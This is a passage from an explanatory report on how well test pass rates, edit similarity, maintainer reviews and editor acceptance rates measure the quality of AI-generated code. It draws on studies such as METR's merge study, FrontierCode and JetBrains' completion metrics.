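The fills for `mean` suggest two reasons. Edit similarity gives a correct answer like Fill B a lower score for differing from the reference, and it doesn't measure the time needed to notice a bug like the one in Fill C. The choice of problems probably widened the gap, because a third of them were chosen because a passing answer looked unlike the reference.

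Dibia and colleagues expected such answers to be fairly rare in practice, reasoning that programmers prefer conventional, familiar code and models learn to write it. That was reasonable for short functions in 2022, but it fits less well with the recent editing test by Zhang and colleagues, where a model judge accepted most of the GPT-5 edits that did not match the reference.

*Practitioners' Expectations on Code Completion* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 599 people at 18 IT companies and reviewed ten years of research papers. Most of the papers scored completions by shared n-grams and edit similarity, but most of the people surveyed did not favour either measure. For completions of a whole statement, 86% cared about grammatical correctness, though an editor can usually flag grammatical errors at once. Only about 13% of the respondents had used Copilot at the time, so the survey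 reflects their hopes more than experience with current tools.

### Ratings made with the solution on the screen

Participants in the Microsoft researchers' study saw the correct code next to the model's code. Anyone who sees Fill C beside the reference will spot the extra slash in seconds. A programmer working in an editor has no reference and may not suspect a fault. The ratings therefore probably understate how much trouble subtle bugs cause, and some of the 90 failures rated useful might have been a nuisance in real work.

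The 0.94 correlation is also less impressive than it looks, because the two questions behind it were nearly the same. Each programmer rated whether the code would make a useful starting point, and then how much work it would take to finish. The accuracy question was instead about whether two programs behave alike, so its lower correlation may come partly from the wording.

Participants also knew which code was the model's when they rated its value, and 59% had never used an AI programming assistant. That could have made them harsher or more generous. Nobody timed an actual repair, so the effort ratings are guesses. Pairs of raters differed by an average of 0.89 points on the five-point scale, so no automatic score could have matched the ratings perfectly.

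The 42% figure is out of date, since current models solve nearly every HumanEval problem. The finding that programmers value code that is easy to finish may well hold for newer models, because it is about people. Evidence that near misses are easy to finish has to come from people who had to finish them.

### When finding the fault costs more than the fix

Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2021), in *Perfection Not Required?*, interviewed 11 software engineers at IBM about a tool that translates Java into Python. The engineers saw real output from a translation model, including a faulty loop that returned wrong values, and many said they would still want the tool. One would accept any code that gave a head start, but would rather work without the tool if its code was "egregiously wrong". Another warned that even trivial errors become annoying when they keep interrupting work on the main problem.

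These engineers were imagining how they would work. Weisz, Muller and colleagues (2022), in *Better Together?*, then had 32 engineers do the work. Each translated one data structure from Java to Python with the help of flawed machine translations and another without help, with 30 minutes for each. That was too little time to finish, and missing code counted as an error. The results were:

| Code | Errors per line | Methods that worked |
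|---|---|---|
| Engineers alone | 0.63 | 31% |
| Machine translations, unedited | 0.37 | 47% |
| Engineers with machine translations | 0.31 | 51% |

The flawed translations clearly helped, but the engineers improved them only slightly. Seventeen of the 32 engineers finished with fewer errors than the translations they had received, and nine finished with more. Many never ran their code, though running it would have exposed many of the errors. Those who received five translations instead of one made no fewer errors and reported more frustration. So a good pass@5 is of little use to someone who has to find the right answer among the five.

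The engineers said the translations made the task easier and faster, but their average effort ratings on a 20-point scale were 10.9 with the translations and 12.1 without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With the translations, they had to review code instead of writing it. About half described problems with the translated code, and several of them said that finding errors was hard or slow. One mentioned places where `size - 1` had become `size`, which is easy to miss when skimming.

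In a much larger study, *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave bugs of this kind to students in an introductory C programming course with 917 participants. The students described a program in English, and GPT-4o mini wrote it. If the code passed hidden tests, the software had the model insert a small bug, such as changing `size - 1` to `size` or counting each item twice, and checked that the altered program still ran but now failed. If the original code already failed, the student saw it unchanged.

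The students handled the two kinds of failure differently. These figures are for the first faulty program in each session:

| | Inserted bug | Ordinary failure |
|---|---|---|
| Student edited the code first | 68% | 45% |
| Student wrote a new request first | 31% | 52% |
| Median change when editing | 4 characters | 24 characters |
| Edits that led to working code before another request | 92% | 63% |

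The inserted bugs were designed to leave the code almost correct. Most students who edited them fixed them with a few keystrokes, but the average change was 22 characters, so some students rewrote far more than the bug required. Pădurean and colleagues warn against reading the table as cause and effect. Students saw an inserted bug only after writing a request good enough to produce correct code, so they may already have understood the task better.

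The students also had help that programmers often lack. They knew from their instructions that the code would probably contain mistakes, and they could run hidden tests to see a failing case. Someone who accepts Fill C with no test for it has no reason to look for a bug. The same near miss can therefore do more harm in a project without good tests.

Professional programmers complain about near misses more than about anything else in these tools. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey named AI solutions that are "almost right, but not quite" as a problem, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-generated code takes more time. These are the shares of respondents who reported each problem, so they do not show how often a near miss wastes more time than it saves.

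### Repair it or start again

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives rough time estimates for larger tasks. METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. It reviewed 15 of the resulting changes by hand and estimated how long a person would need to make each one ready to merge. The average was 42 minutes overall and 26 minutes for the four changes that passed the tests, so the other eleven must have averaged about 48 minutes. The human developers had needed 1.3 hours on average to do these tasks from scratch, so even the failing changes would have saved an average of about half an hour each.

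That saving is only an estimate, which METR calls very rough. It came from comparing each change with the finished human version, an advantage that Dibia's raters also had. The 18 issues came from an earlier METR trial in which experienced developers worked more slowly with AI tools. METR thinks the amount of unfinished work in the agent's changes helps explain that result.

Developers seem to seldom make long repairs to generated code in their own projects. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, followed 5,831 completions that 1,141 developers had accepted in their editor and later edited. The developers abandoned 31% of them within 15 minutes, and 21% of first edits removed the completion. Most completions ended up either nearly intact or gone. In some cases developers tried to adapt the code and then deleted it, which is the worst outcome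 because they also lost the repair time.

The programmers in the 2022 study rated a good deal of broken code as a useful starting point, but developers at work rarely seem to use code that way for long. Both findings can be true. Liang and colleagues had no tests for this code, so they could not say which completions were wrong. A developer may also take an idea from a suggestion, delete the suggestion and write a better version, and the record would show only the deletion.

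Agents that write whole changes show a similar pattern. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Developers kept 59.4% of the agents' code in their saved versions and deleted 29.8%. The agent or the developer rewrote the remaining 11%. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) likewise reports that most merged pull requests from agents went in without revision, though this excludes pull requests that needed too much work to merge.

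However, how long code survives is an uncertain guide to its value. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) used 44 versions of an analysis to compare how long human code and human-supervised agent code last in projects. The agent code lasted longer in 42 versions, but the difference was statistically significant in only 24. People also made 87.7% of the later changes to agent code, so they still did most of the repair work.

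AI agents may take over some of the work of repairing code that fails its tests. In *Don't Regenerate, Debug* (2026), an agent tried to repair 27 near-miss kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations on specialised chips. It fixed 18 of them with one attempt at each. Generating the code from scratch produced working kernels for 11 of the 27 with three attempts at each, and used about five times as many tokens.

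Starting from nearly correct code does not always help a model either. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) tested models on the same tasks both with a buggy program to repair and with only the description. On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet repaired the buggy program for 43.9% of the tasks it could not solve from scratch. But it also solved from scratch 41.0% of the tasks where it failed to repair the buggy program.

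## Why do reviewers reject some code that passes its tests?

Reviewers reject passing code mainly because it contains errors that the tests missed, or because it works but is hard to read, hard to maintain or inconsistent with the rest of the project. In METR's merge study, the maintainers of three open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, a figure adjusted for how often they reject human work.

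A fifth fill for `mean` illustrates the second reason:

```python
# Fill E
total = 0
for i in range(0, len(values)):
    total = total + values[i]
result = total / len(values)
return result
```

Fill E passes both tests for `mean`, so it gets the same score as Fill A. Most Python reviewers would ask for `sum` instead, because Fill E uses five lines where one would do, and every later reader has to check the loop.

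### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email and paid them by the hour. Two work on the machine learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx, and one on the testing tool pytest. These three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The models' pass rates on those 95 tasks were close to their rates on the whole benchmark.

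Epoch AI generated the patches by running five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, a randomly chosen half of those for the 95 tasks. METR presented all the patches as ordinary GitHub pull requests and didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each one, though a maintainer could sometimes have guessed from the style or remembered a human fix.

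For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated from 0 to 100% how close the patch was to something they could merge. METR asked them to review as they normally would, with two exceptions. The code was too old for the projects' automated checks to run, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because it hadn't prompted the models to write any. Overlooking missing tests favours the models, since many projects would send back a fix without a test.

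### Why the maintainers turned down human patches too

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a perfect score and divides each model's merge rate by it. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its normalised score is 50%. The test scores don't need this correction because all the human patches pass the tests.

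Averaged over the five models, the patches passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, and the maintainers accepted patches for about 21%, a gap of 34.9 percentage points. The maintainers accepted 68% of human patches, and dividing the models' acceptance rate by 0.68 raises it to about 31%. METR puts the gap after this normalisation at 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. The maintainers accepted about 37% of the model patches that passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches.

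Dividing by 0.68 makes sense if the maintainers' rejections of human patches were mostly noise. METR has some evidence that they were. The maintainers rated the human patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable change on average, and gave about 85% of them a rating of 80% or more, so most of the objections must have been small. But a maintainer may also have found a real fault in an old patch, or the project's standards may have risen since. When Cognition built the second version of its FrontierCode benchmark from real projects, its reference solution differed from the merged human one in 80% of the tasks, and its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged code. If the maintainers in METR's study were right to reject the human patches, the unnormalised figures are the better guide to how many AI patches were good enough.

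The 68% baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, of which reviewers accepted 32. Its 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 80%. The normalised gap would be about 17 points with a baseline of 54% and about 30 points with a baseline of 80%. METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large at either end of the interval.

The comparison between humans and models is less fair than the one between tests and maintainers. The human patches were final versions, and most could be revised after reviewers commented, while the models had one attempt and no feedback. METR's claim is that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can resolve 60% of real issues without help. It doesn't claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models or that it has found a limit on what the models can do, and it says better prompting would probably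 fix many of the quality problems.

### Missed errors and unmeasured qualities

METR gave the maintainers three reasons to choose from when they rejected a patch. Changes to `mean` can illustrate all three:

| Reason for rejection | Example in a patch to `mean` | Could a test catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality: the patch doesn't solve the problem or has bugs | Fill C, in a project whose only test is `mean([2, 4]) == 3` | Yes |
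| Breaks other code | The patch also makes `mean` return `None` for an empty list, and code elsewhere adds that result to a total | Yes, if tests cover the other code |
| Code quality: the patch is wordy or ignores the project's standards | Fill E | No |

The first two reasons involve false passes, and better tests would have caught at least some of them, but no test of behaviour can catch the third.

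The balance between these reasons for rejection shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on many more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (51 against 30), but the maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Claude Opus 4 hardly raised the merge rate, but many patches that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Most of the gain from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 against 63), but its code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

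The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* give a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from missed errors. They rejected 19.8% of the passing patches from 30 leading systems, while METR's maintainers rejected about 63% of the passing patches they saw. The two sets of patches come from different systems, and both rejection rates include some mistakes. Still, tests much stronger than the benchmark's own would probably have caught only about a third of the patches the maintainers rejected.

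Cognition's first version of FrontierCode includes a good example of a patch that behaves correctly and still fails. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe a task from a C++ project called jsonschema. The model has to write a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings that run over several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently wrote code of this form:

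```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n";
std::cerr << "Second line\n";
```

The maintainer's criteria require this form instead:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "First line\n"
              << "Second line\n";
```

Both versions print the same text in the same place, because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to `std::cerr`, the standard channel for error messages, so no test of the program's current output could distinguish them. But if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, the first version will send one line to the file and leave the other on the screen. Another project's reviewer might have merged the patch and left a comment, but in FrontierCode the requirement is a blocker, so a solution that misses it scores zero.

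### How often did tests reject a good patch?

METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had maintainers review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 tasks. They would have accepted a failing patch for only one of the 27 tasks (3.7%). By contrast, OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it audited from the same benchmark.

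Much of the difference comes from the samples. OpenAI audited the tasks most likely to be faulty, while METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check. Weaker models also often fail tasks with fair tests.

The two groups also counted different things. OpenAI's engineers asked whether a test could reject a correct solution, but a patch that fails such a test may well be wrong anyway. METR counted a patch as valid only if a maintainer would merge it, and the maintainers turned down most of the patches that passed. When a working patch failed because of an unfair test, they would often have rejected it for its style.

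With only 27 tasks, the true share of failing patches that deserved merging could be as high as about 19%. At 19%, the normalised merge rate would rise by about 12 points, which would close half of the gap. METR's own correction uses 3.7% and changes the results little.

### Is the gap growing?

METR also fitted a straight line through the five models' test scores by release date, and another through their merge rates. The test scores rose faster, by 9.6 points a year. The standard error of that difference is 5.5, so it is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. It also depends heavily on which models and projects are in the analysis:

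| Version of the analysis | Average gap, points | Extra yearly rise in the test score, points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, normalised | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| All five models, unnormalised | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn tasks only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx tasks only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest tasks only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

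The gap is at least 18 points in every row, but the trend ranges from strongly positive to negative. On the scikit-learn tasks, the merge rate rose faster than the test score. Sphinx and pytest had one maintainer each, so their figures may reflect one person's standards as much as the project's. METR considers the trend only suggestive.

The blog Entropic Thoughts refitted METR's merge rates and compared the fits by Brier score, an average squared error for which lower is better. A constant merge rate scored 0.0100 and a gently rising line 0.0129, so the blog concluded that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. Five models and a small difference in error are far too little evidence for that conclusion. A merge rate also counts a patch rejected for poor names the same as one rejected because it doesn't work, so it misses the progress that Claude Opus 4 made.

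METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers' decisions. For GPT-5, it was 39 minutes and 2 minutes. The shorter figures are uncertain because they lie at or beyond the edge of the data. About nine in ten of the benchmark's tasks fall into two bands, under 15 minutes and 15 minutes to an hour, and METR had to extrapolate from them.

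### Newer models, graded without a live reviewer

METR's study stops at Claude Sonnet 4.5, and as of mid-November 2026, METR's *Notes*, a running list of its shorter studies, shows no repeat with newer models. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, and the benchmark has little left to measure. According to Vals AI, which runs its own tests of AI models, Claude Opus 5 solves 98% of the tasks that take a person under 15 minutes and 97% of those that take up to an hour. Scores this high make the missing evidence, reviewers' opinions of newer models' code, more important.

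The nearest substitutes are benchmarks with criteria meant to capture a reviewer's judgement in advance. For FrontierCode, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, turning their standards into criteria. Mechanical checks can fail a patch for changing unrelated files or too many lines. If the model writes tests, the grader runs them on the original, broken code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the fix can't show that the fix works. A model judge grades readability and adherence to the project's conventions. To calibrate the criteria, each author had to write four solutions that would score at different points between 0 and 100%.

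Claude Opus 4.8 led the first version in June 2026, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The October version has 43% more blocking criteria per task. It also separates models that had looked similar:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
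| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |

FrontierCode scores measure correctness as well as style. In the new version, Cognition put more weight on thoroughness, such as whether a model that fixes a bug in one place also fixes it in a neighbouring function. A good hidden test could check this kind of correctness, so a low score doesn't show whether the code was wrong or merely unwelcome. Outsiders can't check the criteria because Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, keeps the tasks private. Epoch AI rates the benchmark "Not enough info" on its page for *FrontierCode 1.1*.

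Senior SWE-Bench, from Snorkel AI, has two measures. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass tests of behaviour, and the "tasteful" rate counts those that also satisfy judges on matters such as bloat and fit with the project's practices. Ehrenberg (2026), in *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion*, reports that Claude Opus 5 has a basic rate of 62.1% and a tasteful rate of 34.7%, so about 56% of its passing solutions also satisfied the judges. Ehrenberg describes the basic rate as a 40% improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, which implies a basic rate of about 44% for Opus 4.8. The tasteful rate for Opus 4.8 was 30.5%, so Opus 5 gained about 18 points on the basic rate but only about 4 on the tasteful rate.

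That resembles METR's finding, with models a year newer. But this benchmark averages scores from two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Snorkel says it checked that they agreed with expert human graders. They may still share biases that a maintainer wouldn't have, and the result is weaker evidence than four people reading patches. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*, by Shi, Wei and colleagues at Google (2026), describes the same kind of gap in automated bug repair. It defines valid@k as the share of problems with at least one patch that is really valid, and reports that several leading repair techniques score lower on it than on pass@k.

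### The program that passed more tests and lost

Most of this evidence concerns changes to existing projects, but Szych and Schwerk looked at whole programs. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote the DNA project three times. Only two of the nine programs ran as written, both by GPT-4.1, and a developer fixed the simple errors in the others. Szych and Schwerk then ran their seven tests and sent one program from each model to volunteer developers.

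The developers rated each program on 14 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements cover the structure of the code (for example, whether names reflect their purpose and whether the code is over-engineered), its comments and documentation, and how easy it would be to use, modify and test. At the end, they chose the program they would rather work on:

| Model | Tests passed, attempts 1, 2 and 3 | Attempt shown to developers | Developers who chose it |
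|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3, 2, 5 | 3 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4, 4, 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2, 0, 3 | 1 | 6 |

The paper's stated rule was to show developers the attempt that passed the most tests and to break ties by quality score. Under that rule they should have seen Claude's third attempt, but according to the text they saw the first. The choice for GPT-4.1 is also odd, because its first and second attempts tied on tests, and the first had fewer quality warnings and ran without repairs. It is unclear whether the text is wrong or Szych and Schwerk departed from their rule. Whichever attempt the developers saw, Claude's program passed fewer tests than DeepSeek's, at most three against five.

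Szych and Schwerk say that the survey and the tests both place GPT-4.1 last, but their figures don't support this. The GPT-4.1 program passed four tests, more than any Claude program did. The test results put DeepSeek first, GPT-4.1 second and Claude last, while the developers ranked Claude first, DeepSeek second and GPT-4.1 last.

The developers complained that the GPT-4.1 program had poor comments, little documentation, a chaotic structure and hard-coded settings that a user would want to change. The tests don't cover these faults. SonarQube, which checks code against a list of rules, also missed them and gave all nine programs the top grade for security, reliability and maintainability.

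However, only ten people responded to the survey, although its LinkedIn post got more than 50,000 views. If developers had no preference between the Claude and DeepSeek programs, a split at least as uneven as six to four would still occur about three times in four. The complaints about GPT-4.1 are better evidence, since nobody chose it. There were also only seven tests, two of which no program passed. In both cases, the prompts had left a detail open, such as whether to compare a species with itself. DeepSeek's best program passed the other five.

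### A correlation of 0.92

Other evidence suggests that models that write correct code also tend to write code that is well written. *Beyond Pass@k*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, combines scores for readability, style and ease of review into a composite. Its benchmark has 1,800 coding tasks, each with a profile of a developer's preferred style, and reviews from 120 developers. Across six model families, the composite had a correlation of 0.92 with pass@1.

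With six data points, the standard formula gives a 95% range for the correlation of about 0.43 to 0.99. Averages over whole models also tend to correlate strongly, as BLEU did with pass rates, because a much better model is better at nearly everything. A high correlation is also compatible with METR's result. If every model's maintainer acceptance rate were 24 percentage points below its test pass rate, the two rates would have a correlation of exactly 1, but the tests would still overstate how much of the code was ready to merge.

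The correlation is also of little use for comparing two models of similar strength. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest composite among the models without extra training but not the highest pass@1. When the researchers trained a model on pairs of better and worse code, as ranked by the composite, its composite score rose by 16 points and its pass@1 fell by only one percentage point. So readability can change almost independently of correctness, even though the two rise together across models.

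In a human study, developers reviewed code optimised for the composite in 28% less time and found 15 percentage points more of the defects, which is a practical reason to care about style. A reviewer is more likely to notice the extra slash in Fill C if the surrounding code is easy to read.

### What makes code readable

Which code reviewers find readable is partly predictable. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024) compared developers' readability ratings of AI-written Java with automatic readability scores. Both tended to be higher when a solution was meaningful, concise and in line with style guidelines. The researchers still saw a need for more accurate automatic scores.

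Conciseness may matter most when another person or an AI agent wrote the code. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), people who had built something with a coding agent understood the JavaScript better if it had fewer lines and fewer comments. This is a correlation, and a shorter program may contain less to understand. But it is consistent with the complaints that Szych and Schwerk collected. Their questionnaire includes a question about whether comments are in the places that need them, and the GPT-4.1 program did badly on it. More comments wouldn't have helped, since a version of Fill E with a comment on each line would be longer and no clearer.

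The same study found that users who reviewed each file understood the code better than those who accepted every edit automatically, but less well, on average, than people who had worked with a chatbot. A reviewer may therefore approve a patch without fully understanding the code.

### What reviewers let through

Maintainers' decisions aren't a reliable standard for judging code. Several studies have counted merges in real projects, and many of the merged patches turned out to have problems. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the agents' pull requests for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Many of the merged ones introduced new warnings from Pylint, a Python checking tool, often while removing old ones. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents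 and concluded that a merge doesn't reliably indicate good code. Most of the apparent difference between agents in how many problems they introduced disappeared once the researchers allowed for the size of the changes.

Reviewers also accept claims that nobody has checked. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studied agents' changes meant to make programs faster. Of 30 merged changes it measured, 18 delivered the improvement by its criterion, and 9 brought no significant gain or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old, slow code, so those tests would have failed FrontierCode's check. Including a test made no detectable difference to whether a project merged the change. Changes that mostly deleted code did better than those that added large new mechanisms.

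Problems of this kind lead to later repairs. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and 5,044 human ones from the same projects and period. The odds of later needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agent pull requests as for the human ones. Of the confirmed fixes, 69.6% came from the same agent that had written the original change.

Projects also reject pull requests for reasons unrelated to the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 bug fixes by agents and found that failing tests and incomplete fixes were common among the unmerged ones, but so were workflow and timing problems. Some maintainers reject changes because they suspect AI wrote them. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, studied pull requests that maintainers had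 flagged as low-quality AI output. Maintainers gave no explanation for most of them, and the reasons they did give ranged from build failures to the change looking like AI.

Large numbers of pull requests put pressure on reviewers. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) reports that Apache DataFusion, an open-source engine for querying data, had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. One account opened 12 in under three hours. Lamb, who reviews for the project, still often sees AI code that runs correctly but misunderstands what needed solving, fixes something that troubles no user, or hides a symptom without fixing the cause. SWE-bench can't detect the first two faults, because every task starts from an issue that the developers considered worth fixing.

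Many reviewers now look for signs that a person takes responsibility for the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Roy, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners and found that AI authorship alone was not a reason to reject a pull request. Respondents wanted a limited scope, a rationale grounded in the project, checks beyond the automatic ones, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. METR's maintainers had no author to question about the patches, so their decisions reflect the code alone more closely than merge decisions in a live project do.

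## What do developers' choices in the editor measure?

Developers' choices in the editor measure whether a suggestion looked worth taking at that moment. That depends partly on the code, but also on the developer, the project, and when and how the tool shows the suggestion. The choices give some indication of how productive developers feel, but they were a poor guide to speed in studies that also timed the work.

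Most of the scores discussed so far come from offline evaluation, which tests answers on a stored dataset. Online evaluation measures what developers do with live suggestions, and its results can differ a good deal from offline ones. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022), in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, cite a Microsoft tool that suggests which function to call. The right function was among its top five suggestions 90% of the time offline and 70% of the time in real use.

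### What the editor records

An inline suggestion usually appears as grey text at the cursor. The developer can press Tab to insert it, dismiss it, or keep typing. de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, define three measures that the software company JetBrains uses for its code editors:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions divided by suggestions shown |
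| Cancel rate | Explicitly dismissed suggestions divided by suggestions shown |
| Ratio of completed code | Characters inserted by the tool divided by all characters written |

JetBrains counts pressing Escape, clicking the mouse or moving the cursor as cancelling a suggestion. It does not count continued typing, because it wants the cancel rate to measure how often suggestions annoy developers.

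Suppose a developer sees 100 suggestions in a day, accepts 30, cancels 10 and types past the other 60. The accepted suggestions average 20 characters, and she writes 2,000 characters in all. JetBrains then adds a filter that hides the 50 least promising suggestions, including five that she would have accepted:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | 100 | 50 |
| Accepted | 30 | 25 |
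| Cancelled | 10 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 50% |
| Cancel rate | 10% | 6% |
| Ratio of completed code | 30% | 25% |

The acceptance rate and the cancel rate both improve, but the tool now writes less of her code, and the model behind it hasn't changed.

JetBrains saw much the same pattern when it tested a real filter on live users. One group had the filter and the other did not, and the table gives the relative change:

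| Language | Acceptance rate | Cancel rate | Ratio of completed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | +46.5% | −36.7% | −9.6% (not significant) |
| Python | +32.9% | −15.5% (not significant) | −14.0% (not significant) |
| Kotlin | +47.6% | −35.0% (not significant) | −13.9% (not significant) |

The groups had only 62 to 151 users each, but the fall in the amount of completed code is probably real, because it occurred in all three languages and offline tests had predicted a fall. The filter may still have helped users. Someone who reads 50 fewer suggestions saves time that none of these measures include, and may well be happy to type a few more characters.

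JetBrains also has a model that decides whether to request a suggestion. In a test on about 3,500 users, it blocked around 20% of requests, but suggestions generated per user fell by only 13.8%. De Moor and colleagues think that users changed how they worked, which created new occasions for suggestions. Replaying stored logs can't reproduce such changes, since each suggestion affects what the developer types next.

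Acceptance rates from different tools are hard to compare because the tools count suggestions differently. JetBrains shows only 31% of the suggestions it generates, often because the developer has kept typing in the meantime. Users accept about 31% of those shown, or roughly one in ten of all suggestions generated. Sourcegraph, which makes the coding assistant Cody, counts a suggestion as shown only if it stays on the screen for more than 750 milliseconds. This raises the acceptance rate by excluding many suggestions that the developer had no time to read.

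### Acceptance and the feeling of productivity

The best-known argument for acceptance rate comes from GitHub. In early 2022, Ziegler and colleagues emailed a survey to 17,420 users of the Copilot preview and matched 2,047 responses to the users' activity logs. Users rated statements such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" on a five-point scale. The researchers averaged the 12 ratings into one score for perceived productivity and correlated it with dozens of usage measures:

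| Usage measure | Correlation with perceived productivity |
|---|---|
| Share of shown suggestions that the user accepted | 0.24 |
| Accepted suggestions per hour | 0.21 |
| Accepted characters per hour | 0.16 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 30 seconds | 0.06 |
| Share of accepted suggestions unchanged after 10 minutes | 0.00 |

Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rate correlated with developers' reported productivity more strongly than the other measures they tested. They had expected how much accepted code stayed in the file to matter more, since a developer who accepts a wrong suggestion has to read it and then delete it. Their explanation afterwards was that a suggestion can be a useful template to tinker with. This is consistent with the study by Dibia and colleagues, in which programmers valued some code that failed its tests.

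But 0.24 is a weak correlation, meaning that acceptance rate accounts for about 6% of the variation in how productive users said they felt. The cause could also run the other way, because someone who already likes Copilot may accept more of its suggestions. GitHub sells Copilot, and the survey went only to users who had agreed to receive GitHub's emails.

Copilot ran on Codex in 2022, so its 27% acceptance rate and persistence figures from that year are out of date. The link between accepting suggestions and feeling productive may well still hold, because it is a finding about people.

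Ziegler and colleagues also warned against using acceptance rate as a target. A tool could cut each suggestion in half and offer the second half only after the developer accepts the first. If a developer would have accepted 30 of 100 whole suggestions, the tool would get 60 acceptances out of 130 suggestions, raising its acceptance rate from 30% to 46%. The developer would end up with the same code but press Tab twice as often to accept it.

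They recommend the measure for comparing small changes to a model within the same product, and advise against it when the way the product works has changed a lot. The JetBrains filter is a large change to how the product works.

### What besides the code decides

Fill A is the reference solution for `mean`, but a developer who has already typed `total =` will probably ignore it and keep typing. For reasons like this, developers can accept a suggestion in one file and reject the same one in another.

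In *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that a large technology company's tool had shown to 113 developers on 12 projects over six months. Suggestions were more likely to be accepted when the developer or the project had a higher acceptance rate in the previous week. The length of the suggestion and its similarity to the code above it made no clear difference.

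Jiang and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict acceptance from 12 features. Eleven are averages or counts from the developer's or the project's recent history, and the twelfth is the editor's version number, so none of them describes the suggested code. The network was right 97.3% of the time, but its published precision and recall imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting rejection would have been right about 90% of the time. On a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected suggestions, the network was right 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

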